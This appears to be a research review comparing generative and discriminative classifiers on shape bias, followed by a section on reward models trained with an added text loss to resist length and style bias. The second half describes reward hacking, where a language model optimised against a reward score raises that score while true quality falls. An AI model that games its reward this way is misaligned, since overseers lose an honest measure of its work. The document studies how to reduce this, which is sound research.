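They suggest that a discriminative network can reduce its loss using small patches of texture, while a generative one must assign high probability to images that are coherent as a whole. Adjusting the test image's pixels to raise s before classifying it, as in training, further increased shape bias for hybrids with α of at least 0.3 but had almost no effect at α = 0.

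### Earlier comparisons of unlike models

Earlier studies compared models that differed in much more than their training objective. In *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) tested Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti, which generates an image piece by piece. All three models had much higher shape bias than most discriminative networks, but the researchers acknowledged that they also differed from those networks in size, training data and architecture.

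Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* that Imagen also differs in shrinking each image to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture. They did the same to the input of OpenCLIP, a discriminative model trained on captioned images, and then tried blurring the input instead, without retraining the model in either case.

The table combines results from both papers. Error consistency measures how far a model and a person make mistakes on the same images, beyond what chance would produce.

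| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered images | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with noise | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Parti | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 by 64 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
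| OpenCLIP, images blurred | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.37 |

Blurring gave OpenCLIP the same shape bias as people and a higher error consistency than Imagen, so a generative objective isn't necessary for either. The result also shows that shape bias can change greatly while the network's weights stay the same, as do Jaini and colleagues' own results for CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP reproduces. CLIP's shape bias was 80% when they described each class with one phrase and 57% when they used 80 phrases.

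Wolff and colleagues' explanation fits Imagen best. Jaini and colleagues tested Parti on 256 by 256 pixel images and Stable Diffusion on 512 by 512 pixel images, and both still had a shape bias above 0.9. Something else must have contributed, such as the training data, the noise in diffusion training or the generative objective.

Image size can't explain the differences among Chang Ortega and colleagues' 11 networks either, because all of them received the same input. This makes their experiment better evidence that the objective itself affects shape bias. The generative term may still work by making the network less sensitive to fine detail. Researchers could check this by blurring the α = 0 network's input and comparing its shape bias with that of the hybrids. If blurring raised it to the same level, developers could get the same benefit without the compute-intensive sampling.

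### Why shape bias isn't a test for spurious features

Texture is a real predictor in ImageNet. Bear fur usually means that a photograph shows a bear, both there and in most other collections of photographs. An image of a bottle covered in bear fur has no objectively correct label, so a network that chooses "bottle" is matching a human preference rather than avoiding a mistake.

In other tasks, texture may be the core feature. A pathologist looking for a tumour may need the fine detail that blurring removes. Even for ordinary objects, more shape bias isn't always better. *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (2020) reports that accuracy on new kinds of image first rose and then fell as the researchers increased the shape bias. The best level of shape bias differed between the kinds of image.

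A preference for coherent images also does not necessarily favour core features. A waterbird in a forest is a less typical photograph than a waterbird on a lake, so a model of typical photographs could rely more on the background. Grathwohl and colleagues found signs that their model's p(x) depended on backgrounds. Within each class, the generated images with the highest p(x) all had a centred object on a white background, and those with the lowest had colourful backgrounds, such as forest.

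The benchmark on informative regions is the most relevant to spurious features. The parts of the image that most affected the network's output were concentrated on the object at α = 0.3 but scattered at α = 0. A network that relies less on the background might do better on Waterbirds. However, the researchers describe their maps of these parts as showing what changes the network's energy, −s(x), so the maps may partly reflect what makes an image probable rather than what determines its label. The maps would also be less useful for CelebA, where hair and gender both appear on the person.

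### Human errors and worst-group accuracy

Similarity to people and worst-group accuracy can conflict. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible error consistency on their benchmark is 0.674, which requires an accuracy of 0.67. As accuracy approaches 100%, error consistency approaches zero, because the classifier no longer shares people's mistakes. A classifier that labelled every image correctly would have perfect worst-group accuracy but zero error consistency.

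Grathwohl and colleagues' joint model was harder to fool with small adversarial changes than an ordinary network, but this doesn't show that it avoids spurious features. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, showed in a linear model that training against adversarial changes can increase reliance on spurious features. Joint energy-based training is a different method, so it may not have this effect.

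A direct test would measure worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds or CelebA at each value of α. Nobody seems to have published one for joint energy-based models. The closest result is from Yang and colleagues, whose hybrid autoencoder followed colour as closely as an ordinary classifier did. That experiment used a different kind of model, and in its data colour predicted the label better than shape did.

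The missing test should be quick to run. Chang Ortega and colleagues needed about 18 minutes for one pass through ImageNet's 1.2 million compressed photographs. At that speed, one pass through the Waterbirds training images would take about four seconds. Because the smallest group has so few images, researchers would need to repeat the test many times at each value of α to tell a real effect from chance. They should also include a discriminative network with blurred input, since blurring would remove some of the background's detail.

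## Reward models trained to keep generating text

A reward model is a classifier that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Developers collect prompts with two answers each and record which answer people chose. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the difference between the scores determines its prediction:

p(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

A one-point lead corresponds to a probability of 73%. Training minimises −log p for the answer people chose, so it is discriminative.

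Developers usually build a reward model from a pre-trained language model. The language model's last layer turns the network's internal features, called hidden states, into a score for every possible next token. Developers replace that layer with a new one that has random starting weights and outputs a single number.

### How a score can follow length

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a reward model scored three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. A correct one, which mentioned quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made it wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01. A longer version of the wrong answer, with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66. The model therefore predicted about a 54% chance that people would prefer the longer wrong answer to the correct one.

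Length can predict preference in the training data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that people tend to choose longer answers and answers that agree with them. But some prompts call for a long answer, so length isn't always spurious. In one experiment it cites, balancing the lengths in the training data more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses a narrower standard, under which wordiness alone shouldn't make a reward model prefer an incorrect answer.

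Reliance on length matters more once developers use the score as a target. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a second language model to write answers that score highly. A simpler method, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose quality and length vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the score equals quality plus half of length. The best-scoring of 405 answers would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average in quality, but also about 1.3 above average in length. With stronger optimisation, the score can keep rising while quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation or reward hacking.

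### Adding a text loss

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the text-generating layer and add the score layer beside it. Both layers use the same hidden states, and training minimises:

loss = (1 − α) × preference loss + α × text loss

As in most hybrid networks, the text loss changes the shared features but not the score layer. They tested three versions of it:

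- The first rewards the model for giving the preferred answer a high probability.
- The second rewards it for raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the original language model. This is the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training language models on preferences without a separate reward model.
- The third is the same as the second but leaves out the frozen copy, which saves memory.

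All three use the preference label, unlike the generative term log p(x).

The first version has an unusual form, −log σ(0.1 × log p(answer | prompt)), where σ is the function that turns a score difference into a probability. For an answer with a log probability of −300, this loss is almost exactly 30. With α at its usual 0.01, the text loss contributes about 0.3, while the preference loss starts at about 0.7. The small α keeps the text loss, which depends on hundreds of tokens, from outweighing the preference loss, which depends on a single label.

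The researchers derive the text losses by training the reward model against an adversary, a language model trained to get high scores while staying close to the original model. The adversary's text probabilities follow exactly from the scores, and substituting them into the objective gives the preference loss plus text losses. In the actual method, a separate output layer produces the text probabilities, so they no longer follow exactly from the scores. The derivation therefore motivates the method but doesn't prove that it resists such an adversary.

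### Accuracy with more and less data

They trained most of their models on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs. Each cell below gives accuracy in per cent on new pairs from that collection, then on two collections not used in training, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. All results use Gemma 2B as the base model and the first version of the text loss.

| Training | 8,000 pairs | 40,000 pairs | 400,000 pairs |
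|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features | 62.2 / 68.8 / 67.6 | 63.9 / 68.6 / 68.2 | 63.8 / 66.4 / 69.5 |
| Ordinary | 66.1 / 65.1 / 67.7 | 68.8 / 70.3 / 69.1 | 72.1 / 73.4 / 71.2 |
| Text loss on preferred answers | 69.0 / 71.9 / 69.8 | 71.5 / 78.7 / 73.0 | 73.2 / 79.8 / 73.4 |
| Text loss on web text and books | not tested | 70.8 / 74.5 / 72.9 | 73.0 / 79.2 / 74.3 |

With 400,000 training pairs, the text loss added 1.1 points on familiar data and 6.4 and 2.2 points on the two unfamiliar collections. The model with the text loss trained on 40,000 pairs still did better on both unfamiliar collections than the ordinary model trained on all 400,000. The three versions were about equally good when trained on the full data. With 40,000 pairs, the first version was best, and the DPO version scored only 71.6% on HHH-Alignment.

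HHH-Alignment has only about 220 pairs, so 6.4 points is roughly 14 pairs. A larger base model, Mistral 7B, showed the same pattern on a broader benchmark, RewardBench. Cutting the training data from 400,000 to 40,000 pairs lowered the ordinary model's average from 76.3% to 68.2%, while the average of the model with the text loss fell only from 79.5% to 78.3%. Most of that model's advantage on the smaller set came from reasoning questions, where it scored 82.5% and the ordinary model scored 57.9%. However, label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence, reached 79.7% on those questions without the text loss.

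These are all overall accuracies, so they don't show whether the text loss made the models rely less on length or formatting.

### Optimising answers against the score

To test overoptimisation, Yang, Ding and colleagues used a separate 7B reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They labelled 20,000 pairs with it and trained reward models of the same size or smaller on those labels. They then optimised answers against the trained models and checked the results with the original 7B model.

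In best-of-n sampling with up to 405 answers per prompt, the stand-in's score rose by about 1.5 for answers chosen by the 7B model with the text loss, and by 0.5 for those chosen by the ordinary 7B model. In reinforcement learning, the stand-in's score soon began to fall for the ordinary reward models, even as their own scores kept rising. With the text loss, both scores rose. The reinforcement learning runs omitted the usual penalty for moving away from the original language model, which makes overoptimisation more likely.

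They also trained language models against each reward model and asked GPT-4o to compare the language models' answers to 100 prompts. When the reward model was trained with the text loss, the answers won 68 comparisons and lost 27 for the Gemma reward model, and won 73 and lost 21 for the Mistral one.

This is good evidence that the text loss makes a score harder to exploit, but weaker evidence about its effect on bias towards longer text. The stand-in learned from the same preference collection, so it may share that collection's biases, and Liu and colleagues note that language models used as judges can favour longer text. In one published example, a user asks how to fly a kite in a casual conversation, and the language model trained with the text loss replies with a long guide full of headings and bullet points.

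### A mixed result from another group

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) includes the text loss as a baseline for its own method and also uses 400,000 training pairs from Unified-Feedback. The table gives accuracy without and then with the text loss.

| Base model | Unified-Feedback | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 69.3 → 72.7 | 74.1 → 77.4 | 76.0 → 79.7 |
| Llama 3B | 68.3 → 65.6 | 72.8 → 71.2 | 76.1 → 72.4 |

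On all three tests, the text loss raised the larger model's overall accuracy and lowered the smaller model's. Model size alone can't explain the difference, since the loss had helped the even smaller Gemma 2B. A poorly chosen weight on the loss might explain it, because Yang, Ding and colleagues found that raising that weight, α, to 0.1 hurt accuracy on unfamiliar data.

### Protecting features or learning new ones

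A pre-trained language model has already learned a lot about text, so the text loss may mainly keep preference training from damaging what the model has learned, rather than teach it anything new about its inputs.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how the damage happens. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂. Pre-training has produced the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and a new output layer multiplies this feature by v. The right value of v is 1, but it starts at 0. If x₂ is zero in every training example, training can change v and b₁ but not b₂.

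Fitting v with the feature frozen gives v = 1, which is correct for every input. Training both together with small gradient steps stops at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. Their product is 1, so the training examples fit perfectly, but the output for x₂ is 21% too small. The feature changed to compensate for an output layer that was still wrong, and it changed only in the direction the training data covered.

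The proposed remedy is to train the new layer first with the features frozen, then train the whole network. In this example, the second step would change nothing. Across ten image tests, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 59% accuracy on unfamiliar data, and training only the new layer averaged 66%. The two-step method beat ordinary fine-tuning by about 10 points.

Reward models show only limited signs of this distortion. With 8,000 pairs, frozen features beat ordinary training by 3.7 points on HHH-Alignment but tied on MT-Bench. With more pairs, ordinary training was better on both benchmarks.

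The experiment with web text and books is more informative. That text contains no preference labels and isn't drawn from the answers being judged, yet with 400,000 pairs it worked as well as the preferred answers did. This suggests that the text loss mostly preserves features the model already has, and so prolongs the regularising effect of generative pre-training. But with 40,000 pairs, general text gave only half the gain that the preferred answers gave on HHH-Alignment. The other half could come from learning what answers look like, or from the preference label that decides which answers the model learns to generate.

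Wang and colleagues' other results are also mixed. They trained a model that reads both answers and predicts the token "A" or "B". It keeps the original output layer, so it has no randomly initialized layer to distort the features. Without any text loss, it beat the ordinary reward model on RewardBench by about 6 points at both model sizes, though it was less accurate on data similar to its training data. Reading the two answers together may also have helped.

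They then added a first stage in which the model learned to generate pairs of answers without knowing which one people preferred. This raised RewardBench accuracy by a further 4 to 5 points over a similar model without that stage. In a separate test on summaries, accuracy was 74.7% when the first stage used summaries and 67.4% when it used other kinds of text. This suggests that the first stage does more than protect general language ability, because otherwise the kind of text probably wouldn't matter so much.

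To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare training with and without the text loss in two settings:

- They could first fit the new score layer with the features frozen. If the text loss works by preventing distortion, it should then add little.
- They could start the same network from random weights. It would have no pre-trained features to protect, so any gain would have to come from learning to generate the answers.

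Li and colleagues found no effect from adding a text loss when they trained toxicity classifiers from scratch, which fits the first explanation. Researchers could also replace the text loss with a penalty on changes to the hidden states, which would protect the features without training the model to generate text. They could measure how much the preference label contributes by training the model to generate both the preferred and the rejected answers.

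*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) describes an earlier system that combined the two tasks without separating these effects. Its models judge whether a solution is correct while continuing to train on text, using the sum of the two losses.

### Scoring answers by their probability

A reward model can also compute its score from text probabilities instead of using a separate score layer. The score is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the reward model and its probability under the original language model. This approach keeps the pre-trained output layer, so it should generalise better if a randomly initialised score layer were the only problem.

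In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared scoring answers by their probability with scoring them through a separate layer, using six language models and the same data and preference loss. Scoring by probability usually did worse on familiar answers and on paraphrased or translated ones, but did as well or better on mathematics and code. They explain that training raises the probability of particular words, which may not raise the probability of another answer with the same meaning and can even lower it. Keeping the text layer to shape the features is therefore different from using it to score answers.

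*RM-Bench* found the opposite ranking. On four preference datasets, models that scored by probability were 2 to 5 points more accurate than models with a score layer. The two papers used different training data and tests, so which scoring method is better may depend on the data and the tests.

### Direct tests of style

*RM-Bench* also comes closest to testing whether the text loss reduces style bias. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues prepared a correct and an incorrect answer in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings. "Hard" accuracy is the accuracy on comparisons where the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style, which makes it much like accuracy on a minority group.

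They tested an 8B model with the same name as the one Yang, Ding and colleagues trained with the text loss. They also tested FsfairX, another group's model, which has the same base model and training data but no text loss.

| Comparison | FsfairX | With text loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer more elaborate | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Same style | 71.3% | 72.7% |
| Incorrect answer more elaborate | 43.3% | 48.6% |
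| Incorrect answer more elaborate, chat only | 18.6% | 22.2% |

The model with the text loss did worse when style favored the correct answer and better when style favored the wrong one, as one would expect if it relied less on style. But different groups trained the two models, so other training choices could explain the difference. The improvement in chat was only 20 of 549 comparisons, and both models still chose the more elaborate wrong answer about four times out of five.

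A controlled test could borrow the method Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred training answers and 20% of rejected ones. In the test set, they added it to 30% of both. An ordinary reward model reached 59.2% accuracy on familiar prompts, compared with 70.6% when trained without the phrase.

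If the phrase was added to each answer independently, then in 94% of the training pairs where only one answer contained it, that answer was the preferred one. Even an ideal classifier would rely heavily on such a strong clue. A model that always chose the answer with the phrase when only one contained it would score about 62% on the test, so the ordinary model seems to have relied on the phrase almost completely.

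Their own method splits the hidden features into two parts, lets only one affect the score, and trains the other not to predict preference. Its accuracy fell by just 1.7 points. Their main comparison doesn't include the text loss, but researchers could add it to the ordinary model and repeat the test with phrases of varying reliability. They could also use pairs like those in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which exaggerate length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness without changing the rest of the answer. Testing several features at once matters because correcting one bias can push optimisation towards another, as *Reward Bias Substitution* argues.
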